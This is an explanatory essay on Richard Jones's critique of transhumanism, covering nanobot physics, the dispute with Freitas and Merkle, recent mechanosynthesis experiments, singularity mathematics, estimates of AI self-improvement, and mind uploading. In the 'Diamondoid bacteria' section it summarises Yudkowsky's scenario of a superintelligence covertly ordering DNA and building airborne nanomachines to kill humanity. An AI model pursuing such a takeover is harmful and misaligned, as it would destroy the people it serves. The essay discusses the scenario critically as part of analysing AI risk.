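# Richard Jones's "Against Transhumanism": his case against singularity and mind-uploading forecasts, and the replies

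## The book and the nanotechnology argument it grew from

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome basic human limits, including ageing and death. The British physicist Richard A.L. Jones attacked it in *Against Transhumanism*, a free 54-page ebook he released in January 2016. The book collects lightly edited essays from his blog, Soft Machines, and from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

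Jones is an experimentalist who studies polymers and biological molecules at interfaces. He earned his degrees at Cambridge, moved to the University of Sheffield in 1998 and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2006, according to Nikola Danaylov's *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism* (2016). From 2007 to 2009 he was senior adviser on nanotechnology to the UK's main funder of engineering and physical science, so he knew first-hand what nanotechnologists were promising and what they were achieving.

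Jones mostly had in mind the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and best-selling author. Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the technological singularity to arrive in 2045, when progress becomes so fast that nobody can predict life beyond that point. Jones quoted him in a 2008 Soft Machines post, *Coming soon (or not)*, as predicting that intelligent nanorobots will work throughout our bodies and brains in the years before the singularity. That prediction relies on Eric Drexler's plans for atomically precise manufacturing. The book's other target is mind uploading, which means running a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would.

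The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco reviewed the book in *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones* (2016). After an opening chapter, the book has one chapter each on transhumanism's Christian and Marxist roots, nanotechnology, uploading, and the harm transhumanism does to the way people think about technology. Much of the technical detail comes from Jones's blog, where between 2005 and 2009 he listed the engineering problems of nanobots (robots small enough to work inside the bloodstream or brain), answered his critics point by point, and checked some of Kurzweil's scientific references.

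### Why diamond should beat protein

Nanotechnology is Jones's own field, and his argument about it set the pattern for the others. He grants that a proposed technology is possible in principle, then tries to show that its promoters have applied an engineer's intuition where the physics is different.

Drexler set out molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed rigid, atom-precise machines, with cogs and gears made of diamond or an equally stiff material, that would manufacture things atom by atom. Making anything large this way would take an enormous number of machines. In *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (2008), an article for IEEE Spectrum, Jones estimates that a human cell has about 10¹⁴ atoms and a pancreas at least 80 billion cells, which makes about 8 × 10²⁴ atoms. A single microscope tip placing a million atoms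 per second would need some 250 billion years to build one. Drexler first proposed solving this with assemblers that copy themselves, so that their number keeps doubling. He later proposed a nanofactory with countless tiny production lines running side by side.

The argument for such machines starts from biology. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies. Protein motors turn chemical energy into movement. So molecular machines can exist, and they can even follow instructions. Evolution made them from floppy materials by blind trial. Proponents reason that engineers should do better, because they have diamond and can plan ahead.

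Jones accepts the first half of this argument, but he objects to the inference from "stiffer and better planned" to "better", because stiffness is useful in bridges and gearboxes, while conditions inside a cell are very different. In his 2004 Physics World article, *The future of nanotechnology*, he names three differences.

Drag affects a small object in water much more, relative to its inertia, than it affects a large one. The Reynolds number, Re = ρvL/η, gives the ratio of inertia to drag, where ρ is the density of the fluid, v the object's speed, L its length and η the fluid's viscosity. For a human swimmer it is around a million, and the swimmer glides after each stroke. For a device one micrometre long that moves ten micrometres a second, it is about 0.00001. Such a device stops at once when its motor stops, which is why Jones compares the water to molasses.

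Brownian motion also disturbs the device. Water molecules strike it from all sides, and because it is so small, the impacts do not cancel out. They push the whole machine about at random, and heat makes its parts flex as well. A part on a mounting of stiffness k moves from its resting place by roughly √(k_BT/k), where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, this displacement is about 0.02 nanometres for a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and 0.2 nanometres, longer than the bond between two carbon atoms, for 0.1 newtons per metre. Using diamond raises k, but a thin diamond strut is far less stiff than a block of diamond.

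The remaining problem is that small objects tend to stick together. An object shrunk to a thousandth of its length has a thousand times as much surface area relative to its volume, so forces between surfaces dominate. The van der Waals force, a weak attraction between nearby molecules, is enough to make small parts seize up. Jones wrote that a miniature submarine "would probably just stick to the first surface it encountered".

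Cells make use of these same effects. Random motion carries molecules to their partners, and sticky surfaces of matching shape hold them there, so structures assemble without any arm to place the parts. Protein motors change shape under random collisions, while chemical fuel biases the direction. Jones calls engineering that works this way soft nanotechnology, and thinks that rigid machines must overcome the conditions that soft ones use.

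How much this proves depends on how well one thinks evolution optimizes. Jones suspects that life is close to the best design for the nanoscale. He admits that evolution may not always find the optimum, but says he would be very surprised if engineers could beat it. That seems too strong. Evolution can reach a design only through an unbroken chain of viable organisms, and no such chain leads to a jet engine or a silicon chip. The physics gives good reason to expect a rigid machine to have trouble in water, but much less reason to think that cells are the best possible design.

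### The exchange with Freitas and Merkle

Jones had already turned these worries into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a late 2005 post on his blog, Soft Machines. He asked whether small diamond parts keep their shape or their surfaces rearrange, whether a mechanism can work when its supports wobble as much as its moving parts, how much friction there will be, and whether anyone can design the motor in full. Drexler's motor is ingenious, a kind of Van de Graaff generator run backwards, but *Nanosystems* gives only the outline. Jones also asked how molecules get in and out of a sealed machine, and how anyone would get from present tools to the first such device. He told his commenters to read the post as a referee's report on a $50 million proposal, which he would reject while awarding $2 million for preliminary studies.

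Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the main theorists of diamond nanomachines, responded to the 2008 article in a letter to IEEE Spectrum, which the Foresight Institute posted as *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008). ("Diamondoid" here means diamond and similarly stiff materials; mechanosynthesis means making chemical bonds by pushing reactive molecules into position.) They made nine brief points and called the problems Jones had raised "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones replied to all nine points in February 2009 in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, published on Soft Machines.

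Freitas and Merkle said that chemists can already control how strongly proteins stick to nanoparticles, and that diamond particles are biocompatible and inert. Jones replied that coatings of polymer "brushes" keep proteins off in a test tube but work much less well in the body, which clears brush-coated drug capsules fairly quickly. He added that proteins do stick to diamond-like coatings on implants, and that blood tolerates these coatings because one protein, albumin, sticks to them in preference to fibrinogen, which would encourage clotting. Jones is right about the chemistry, but a film of albumin on the hull need not stop a machine whose moving parts are all inside.

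Freitas and Merkle's next point was that the gears will sit in sealed housings. Jones's best argument is his reply to this. A computer chip made in a clean room works in a dirty office because only electrical signals cross its casing. A medical nanobot has to exchange molecules with the blood, and any opening that admits the right molecules can also admit wrong ones. Cells have selective pumps, but these are flexible and make mistakes, which a cell can tolerate. A machine with bare reactive surfaces inside can't tolerate many. One commenter on the 2005 post suggested a "six sigma" valve, a manufacturing term for 3.4 errors per million. At an intake of a million molecules a second, that valve would let in three or four wrong molecules every second. A nanobot that only took measurements and sent signals might avoid the problem, much as a pacemaker does, but one that repairs cells could not,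 and Jones knew of no convincing design for the valve it would need.

The argument over thermal noise is more evenly balanced. Freitas and Merkle observed that diamond motors, unlike biological ones, do not need thermal noise to work. Jones agreed, but replied that such motors can't escape it either, so it can only hurt them. Freitas and Merkle's side does have good evidence that noise is tolerable, since scanning probe microscopes position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. But these microscopes have solid frames that sit on a laboratory bench, and Jones was asking about machines whose frames are molecules too. He accepted Drexler's calculation that a molecular arm could hold its tip steady to within an atom's width, but he doubted that a whole mechanism would work with that much movement, and he asked for simulations in which the mountings shake as well. The evidence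 in that exchange left the question open.

Freitas and Merkle have a slightly stronger case on friction. They cited superlubricity, in which friction nearly disappears when two rigid crystals slide out of alignment, so that the atoms of one never settle into the hollows of the other. Jones agreed that the effect is real but doubted whether small, flexible parts would show it, because bending them turns some of the energy of the intended motion into heat. In the 2005 post he had also cited simulations that gave much more friction than the estimates in *Nanosystems*. Freitas and Merkle also have a case on the stability of diamond. Jones cited calculations in which the surfaces of diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearrange, but adamantane, a ten-carbon cage cut from the diamond lattice and capped with hydrogen, melts at about 270 °C without turning into graphite. Only some small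 diamond shapes are stable, so a designer would have to check each one.

The last dispute was about how much research had been done. Jones had written of 15 years of intense research, and Freitas and Merkle answered that diamond nanomachinery had received "zero years" of it. Jones pointed out that both men had held research jobs in the subject, and that more than 1,300 papers had cited Don Eigler's 1990 work on moving single atoms. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he guessed that scanning tunnelling microscopy had received about £1 billion. Little of that money went on building with diamond. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, the physicist Philip Moriarty, a critic of Drexler's programme, said in 2005 that nobody had performed even the most basic step, pulling a hydrogen atom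 off a diamond surface. "Zero" was an exaggeration, but Freitas and Merkle were nearer the truth about their own speciality, so slow progress before 2008 is weaker evidence against diamond machines than Jones made it out to be.

### What Jones does not claim

In his 2004 book *Soft Machines*, Jones wrote that he did not think Drexler's approach to nanotechnology contradicted any physical law. He repeated the concession to Freitas and Merkle, writing that none of his objections proves impossibility, but that what physics permits is "not necessarily likely, let alone inevitable". According to Prisco, the ebook takes the same position. IEEE Spectrum's contents page stated in 2008 that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics", but Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out at the time that Jones's article doesn't say that.

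Jones's claim is therefore about difficulty and dates, and Prisco largely agrees with him on dates. Prisco expects molecular nanotechnology to arrive in the time of "our grandchildren, or theirs", and finds Jones's predictions more plausible than Kurzweil's. The record so far also fits Jones's view. Kurzweil predicted that nanobots would supply fully convincing virtual reality by 2030, and none is close to being built. The nanoscale devices that have reached patients by the billion are the soft, self-assembling lipid particles that carry mRNA vaccines.

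### Carbon on silicon

Research on rigid nanotechnology has also advanced after a long quiet period. Moriarty tried mechanosynthesis on diamond but gave up after about ten months because the surface was so hard to image. The recent results come from the company CBN Nano Technologies. For years its researchers filed patents instead of publishing journal papers, as one of them explains in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post announcing the group's first experimental preprint.

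A scanning tunnelling microscope usually maps a surface with a sharp needle whose last few atoms are hard to control. The CBN group inverts this arrangement by scattering tall, purpose-made molecules on flat silicon and bringing a flat-ended silicon chip down over them. Each molecule then serves as a tool of known structure, and the chip is the workpiece. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), the group removed the iodine cap from one such molecule and used the molecule to pull a chosen hydrogen atom off the chip.

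Adding atoms is harder than removing them, because the added atoms have to detach from the tool. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports the transfer of a pair of carbon atoms from a tool molecule to a silicon chip. At 4 kelvin, the researchers set the voltage to zero, so that no current could drive the reaction, and switched off the automatic height control. They then repeatedly brought the chip and molecule together and apart, going 50 picometres deeper each time and taking an image after each increase. The carbon pair bonded to the chosen site and stayed there. The group has since formed carbon–carbon bonds through repeated operations, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, which also notes that Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the three main papers.

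Both sides had asked for these results. Jones's sixth challenge called for a true mechanosynthetic step, and the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, which credits his and Moriarty's criticisms, lists the demonstrations in order. Removing hydrogen and placing a carbon pair, by mechanical force alone, are near the top. Diamond is the preferred material for both, but CBN used silicon. Later items are a repeatable building sequence on diamond, a sizeable three-dimensional diamond structure, and arrays of tools that work in parallel.

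The experiments change little for nanobots in the blood. They take place at 4 kelvin, where the formula for thermal wobble gives a figure almost nine times smaller than at body temperature, and in a vacuum chamber without water or protein. They bear more on one of Jones's less careful claims, that machines which work only in the cold and in a vacuum would have almost no economic importance. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, objected in Soft Machines' comments that a largely automatic factory for solar cells could pay for its own liquid helium. Jones replied that he could not think of a commercial process that needs both extreme cold and ultra-high vacuum, and that either is painfully expensive. Anissimov has the better argument, because a product does not have to work under the conditions of the factory that made it. Jones had to grant Freitas and Merkle the same point about nanobots.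 Whether such a factory could ever be profitable depends on its speed, and the present method places carbon two atoms at a time. Automation may help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has built an AI system that manipulates single molecules.

### Diamondoid bacteria

Meanwhile the old dispute had returned in the debate over AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. In a 2022 essay he sketched how a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, might do it. In his scenario, it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, gets someone to mix the resulting proteins into a first, crude nanofactory, and uses that to build "diamondoid bacteria" that spread through the air and into people's blood.

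Critics answered much as Jones had answered Kurzweil. They said the proposal broke no physical law, but each apparently simple step would take years of laboratory work, and even a brilliant designer would have to wait for experiments. Jones had identified the weakest step in 2005. Drexler, too, hoped to use soft, protein-like machines to make hard ones, and Jones could not see how anyone would cross between "two completely incompatible environments", one wet and one dry. By 2014 he was less critical, calling the transition completely unclear but saying he could not rule it out on technical grounds. The CBN experiments do not settle whether the transition is possible, because they skip the soft stage.

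Yudkowsky's defenders reply that diamondoid bacteria were only an illustration, and that an AI bent on killing people could use an engineered germ. If so, the difficulty of building diamond machines is a poor reason to feel safe, though anyone persuaded by the diamondoid story should be somewhat less sure of the conclusion without it. Jones is also optimistic about what engineers can do with biology. When Open Philanthropy asked him in 2014 how he would spend £100 million on molecular machines, he said he would consider, among other projects, making something like artificial bacteria. He thought these would in some ways resemble the "grey goo" of runaway replicators that Drexler had warned about.

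## Whether exponential progress leads to a singularity

Jones's objection to the singularity is much shorter than his case against nanobots. Kurzweil's forecasts depend on exponential growth, and his main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Jones points out in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, a 2015 post on Soft Machines, that exponential growth has no singularity. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year gets very large, but it is always finite.

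A finite-time singularity requires growth that is faster than exponential. Jones's example is 1/(t − t₀), where t is the time and t₀ is a fixed date. (The sign is wrong for a growing quantity, which would be 1/(t₀ − t).) Ten years before t₀, the corrected quantity equals 0.1 and is growing at 10% a year. One year before t₀, it equals 1 and is growing at 100% a year. At t₀ it is infinite. For technology to do the same, its annual percentage improvement would have to keep rising.

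Jones doesn't think this is absurd. People use technology to develop more technology, and faster computers help engineers design better chips. But as chip components shrink, the remaining problems get harder, so the outcome depends on whether the tools improve faster than the problems get harder. He thinks they did for a while during the industrial revolution, when the rate of progress rose before settling at a higher level. In 2015 he wasn't sure that even a one-off rise of that kind was under way.

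### A worked example

A simple equation, not Jones's own, shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose the level of some technology, x, starts at 1 and grows according to dx/dt = 0.2·x^p. Its percentage growth rate is then 0.2·x^(p−1), which starts at 20% a year for any value of p.

The exponent p combines Jones's two forces. If better tools multiply the growth rate by x^a and harder problems divide it by x^b, then p = 1 + a − b. So p is greater than 1 only if better tools speed up growth more than harder problems slow it down (a > b).

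| Year | x if p = 0.5 | x if p = 1 | x if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With p = 1 the growth is exponential. With p = 0.5 the growth rate falls, halving to 10% by year 10. With p = 1.5 the rate reaches 200% in year 9, and a year later x is infinite. For any p above 1, x becomes infinite after 5/(p − 1) years, so p = 1.1 takes 50 years. After one year the results for p = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are almost the same, so it would be hard to distinguish them from early data.

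The exponent also has to stay above 1. Suppose p is 1.5 for five years, which doubles the growth rate to 40%, and then drops to 1. The rate stays at 40%, and x is about 30 in year 10. That is much more than 7.4, but the growth is exponential again, at a higher rate. Jones interprets the industrial revolution this way.

### What singularitarians mean by the word

A reader objected, in the comments on Jones's post, that Kurzweil's curve is steeper than an exponential. The wheel took thousands of years to spread, the steam engine hundreds, television decades and the smartphone only a couple of years. If the pace of adoption is itself speeding up like this, the curve is closer to exp(exp(t)), an exponential of an exponential. Its percentage growth rate rises forever, but as the reader went on to say, the curve is still finite at every date, like an ordinary exponential. This is because the growth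 rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity that is growing, which is too slow to produce a singularity. A rising percentage growth rate is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a finite-time singularity.

A better reply is that few singularitarians expect a literal infinity. They use "singularity" to mean either that the future will become unpredictable or that an "intelligence explosion" will occur, the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 term for what happens when machines design better machines. Neither requires any quantity to become infinite. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies a quantity by about a million, which could easily make the future unpredictable.

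Jones knows that "singularity" is a metaphor, and his own account of infinities in physics helps those who forecast one. Sam Edwards, who founded Jones's branch of polymer physics, treated a polymer molecule as a worm that wiggles at every scale, however small. His theory produces infinities because it ignores the fact that real molecules stop wiggling at the size of an atom. Physicists take such an infinity as a sign that the theory has broken down. By the same reasoning, an equation that makes technology infinite in some year must fail before that year, but it might fail only after technology has grown a millionfold.

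The mathematical point is therefore a weaker objection than it first seems. It does show that neither 2045 nor any other year is special on an exponential curve, because the curve has the same shape everywhere. To get a date, a forecaster has to pick a level of technology and argue that life changes when the curve reaches it. The question about tools and difficulty also remains, and it matters much more.

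Jones also objects, though only in a parenthesis, that it makes no sense to describe technological progress in general by a single number. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every couple of years, while steam turbines, as the same reader noted, barely improved in fifty years. If Jones is right, rapid progress in chips is no evidence about any other technology, and Kurzweil needs separate evidence for each of his predictions.

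### Two papers on brain interfaces

In a 2009 post on Soft Machines, Jones checked a little of that evidence: the support for Kurzweil's forecast of virtual reality from nanobots by 2030. Kurzweil had written that electronic devices could already exchange signals with neurons in both directions without touching them, citing two papers in his footnotes.

One was by Weis and Fromherz, who worked on "neuron transistors" at a Max Planck Institute. (Jones's post dates the paper to 1977, a misprint for 1997; its journal, Physical Review E, began in 1993.) Fromherz's work showed signals passing both ways between neurons and transistors. But the neurons had to sit directly on the transistor's gate, the part that controls the current, so the researchers grew them there in a flat layer. Nobody had made this method work in a living brain, and Jones found it hard to see how anyone could.

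The other paper, by Winter and colleagues in 2001, was about quantum dots, which are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across. Kurzweil wrote that these had been used to communicate non-invasively with neurons. In fact, the researchers had found a way to attach the dots to the surface of neurons, and suggested that future devices "could" control neurons. Jones looked through the later papers that cited this one and found no progress towards that goal.

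Kurzweil misdescribed both papers. These errors weaken his forecast, because he presented contact-free communication as something scientists had already achieved. The brain implants that now let paralysed people move a cursor still use electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain. Two references from a long book can't show how reliable the rest are, although Jones says he chose the example more or less at random.

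### Superintelligence and the returns to research

Singularitarians answer Jones's question about tools and difficulty by predicting that AI will outpace the growing difficulty, because a machine that can do research can improve itself. In the 2015 post, Jones mentions this hope and adds only "We shall see." He does not argue there that a superintelligence is impossible or that it could not improve its own design. In 2009, he had written that most critics thought the singularity misguided rather than dangerous. In their 2016 interview, he and Danaylov discussed whether progress is accelerating and why there are so many physicists on both sides of the argument about AI.

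Others have tried to measure what Jones left open. The most useful early attempt is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating, assuming that AI can do all the work of AI research and that the stock of computer hardware stays fixed.

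They explain the idea with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows down. If each takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. This infinite series adds up to eight months, at which point the model gives infinite progress, the kind of finite-time singularity Jones described.

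Eth and Davidson measure the balance with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. In the terms of the worked example, p = 2 − 1/r, so r = 1 gives p = 1 and r = 2 gives p = 1.5.

Historical estimates of r vary widely. The central estimate is 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. After allowing for gains that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4. But that progress came while computing power was growing fast, and researchers need computers to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. This corresponds to p between 0, where software improves by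 the same absolute amount each year, and 1.5. Their evidence does not settle Jones's question, but it does show that acceleration is a serious possibility.

Training time is another obstacle, because an improved design has to be trained before it can help with research. Burtsev (2026) included this delay in a mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. In the model, the delay limits how fast the feedback can build up, however much research effort goes in. If each gain produces a gain twice as large in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the extra progress can at most double every six months. A fixed delay therefore prevents progress in the model from becoming infinite in a finite time, but still allows very fast growth.

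### The pace of AI since 2024

Jones doubted in 2015 that there had been even a one-off rise in the rate of progress. AI progress has since sped up. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a person would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length used to double every 7 months, and for recent models it doubles about every 3.5 months.

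Both rates roughly doubled. But the Epoch index has followed a straight line since the change, much as in Jones's account of the industrial revolution. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, compared companies separately and found that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The industry's leading edge did not speed up twice, since Anthropic took over the lead as OpenAI had before it. On this reading, each company got the same one-off boost from the same new training method.

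However, an index that Epoch AI built from the test WeirdML V2 has risen at a constant rate throughout, perhaps because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This difference between measures gives some support to Jones's complaint about single numbers. A claim that progress is "faster than exponential" also depends partly on what the researcher chose to plot, because a quantity that grows exponentially makes a straight line if one plots its logarithm.

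In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of writing and code. The measure is called loss, and it falls as prediction improves. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

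That looks like the rising rate Jones asked for, but it may partly reflect a delay in scaling up pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the data show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mainly through later stages of training that this measure leaves out. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the sevenfold figure is high partly because the earlier rate was so low.

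There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend could be an artefact of the measurement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader indexes do not show the same bend, and gives METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The bend is probably real, but with less than a year of data after it, nobody can tell whether the rate will keep rising.

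### How much AI speeds up AI research

Burtsev makes the related point that fast progress alone doesn't show that the feedback is strong, because extra money, computers or researchers can speed up growth without strengthening the feedback. In the worked example, they raise the 0.2 and leave p unchanged. To learn about p, we need to know how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

AI does a growing share of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating more and more of this work to its own models, though it adds that a system able to design its successor without people is "not there yet". People who write code at Anthropic now merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and one of METR's *Notes* argues that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share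 of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns figures like these into a test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and computers stopped growing. Under this test, progress keeps accelerating if the total elasticity, which is the same as p, is greater than 1.

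Cunningham and colleagues apply the test by multiplying three numbers and checking whether the product is above 1. The first, the return on research, is about 1, because algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. The second, the effect of better algorithms on capability, is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch index. The third is how much each extra point on that index adds to research productivity, and it would have to be at least 15% for the product to reach 1. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, over a period in which the index rose 16 points. That is only 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate.

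On these figures, p is below 1 by a thin margin. The same paper lists a 2026 estimate that algorithms of all kinds improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But if the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point, which is below either threshold. Research effort has also probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would raise the threshold. We can say only that the feedback is probably below the level Jones's argument requires, and that it seems to be getting stronger.

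Even if p rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the high ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and then has to wait for the parts it can't improve. They also think AI could improve faster at AI research without improving faster at everything else. Jones's objection to a single measure of progress applies well to that case, since the abilities that feed back into AI research might improve much faster than medicine or manufacturing. But in a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they do not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

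Progress that fails Jones's test could also be very fast. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They think this pace is roughly comparable to that of AI today, but their example starts with machines that can already do all AI research.

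## Whether a person's mind could be uploaded

Jones gave mind uploading far more technical attention than the singularity. He made his case in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a long post on Soft Machines written soon after the 2014 film *Transcendence*, and the ebook's fourth chapter keeps the post's conclusions. His working definition of uploading requires measuring the state of a person's brain accurately enough to run a simulation that predicts what they will do and convinces an outside observer that it has captured who they are. He admits that this definition glosses over some deep conceptual questions.

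Jones concludes that nobody now alive will be uploaded, and says there is "nothing tentative" about that. He also doubts that anyone ever will be, but is much less certain. He doesn't appeal to a soul or to unknown physics. He even thinks the brain is a computer, though one so unlike the computers we build that the comparison misleads people.

Jones still describes the obstacles to uploading as "insurmountable" in a later article, *Could We Upload A Brain To A Computer* (2016). The article can give the impression that he changed his mind, because it appears on General Electric's website with the summary that the transfer "could be possible in a few decades". Jones gives that timescale only for mapping the connections of a dead, sliced brain. Whoever wrote the summary seems to have confused mapping with uploading.

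### Mapping the connections

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Jones thinks a simulation would certainly need a complete map of these connections, called a connectome. Mapping them is hard because the thinnest fibres are only hundreds of nanometres across, and the fibres of a single neuron can spread through a large volume. Magnetic resonance imaging works on a living brain but only shows details down to about a millimetre, and a sharper image needs a steeper magnetic gradient than anyone can sustain across a whole head. Electron microscopes can resolve the fibres, but only in thin slices, so the brain must be dead before mapping starts. Some proponents hope nanobots will read the brain from inside, but Jones's earlier objections to nanobots apply here too.

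Jones expected someone to map a human brain within decades by slicing and imaging it. Slicing is still standard because it is the easiest way to stop the tissue above and below a fibre from blurring the image (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). When Jones wrote, the only complete map was of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes finished maps of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with 523 million synapses. That cube is about 0.2% of a mouse brain. The largest human sample is the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so cells.

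The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the larval zebrafish. At that rate, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace than those of a larval zebrafish.

Jones notes that even a perfect map of a dead brain would leave out its electrical state, its ion gradients and "what the molecules are doing". The electrical state may matter less than he suggests. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the circulation until the brain is electrically silent, and Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point out that long-term memories survive this. A simulation might therefore be able to start without the pattern of electrical activity the brain had at death. But the molecules stay in place during such an operation, and Jones's main argument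 is about them.

### The phone chip and the brain

Jones uses the example of a mobile phone's processor, which engineers simulate before they build it. A sceptical physicist might think this impossible, because the atoms in every chip are arranged differently and no computer could keep track of all the electrons. The simulation works because a transistor switches at a clear threshold, so small differences in the arrangement of atoms don't change the result. The processor therefore has a digital abstraction layer, a level of description at which an engineer can predict its logical operations without knowing the underlying physics.

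Chips have this layer because people designed it into them, but nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect one there. Processing information also continually changes the brain's hardware, as learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others.

Jones argues that the basic unit of biological computing is the molecule. An ion channel is a protein that changes shape when the voltage across a cell's membrane changes, which opens or closes a pore. Other proteins change shape to release chemical signals at a synapse, to receive them, and to adjust the synapse's strength afterwards. Jones cites a 1995 paper by the biologist Dennis Bray, who showed that a protein can work as a logic gate. For example, an enzyme might make its product only when molecule A is attached and molecule B is not. The product can then attach to another protein, which links the gates into a network. Such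 a network lets a single cell swim towards food without any neurons. Neurons inherited this machinery and added fast electrical signals. Jones concludes that a true simulation would have to work at the scale of molecules.

That would be enormously expensive. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation with estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time:

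| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Neurons that fire or stay silent | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical currents within each neuron | 10²² |
| Amounts of each protein | 10²⁶ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The fastest supercomputers already exceed 10¹⁸ operations per second. Reaching 10²² would take about 13 more doublings, and reaching 10⁴³ would take about 83. Jones is right that no foreseeable computer could follow every molecule in a brain.

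But a simulation doesn't necessarily have to track every molecule, even though the brain works through molecules. The strength of a synapse depends partly on how many receptors of each kind it has. A simulation could store those numbers and ignore how each receptor moves, much as an engineer can calculate the pressure in a tyre without tracking the air molecules.

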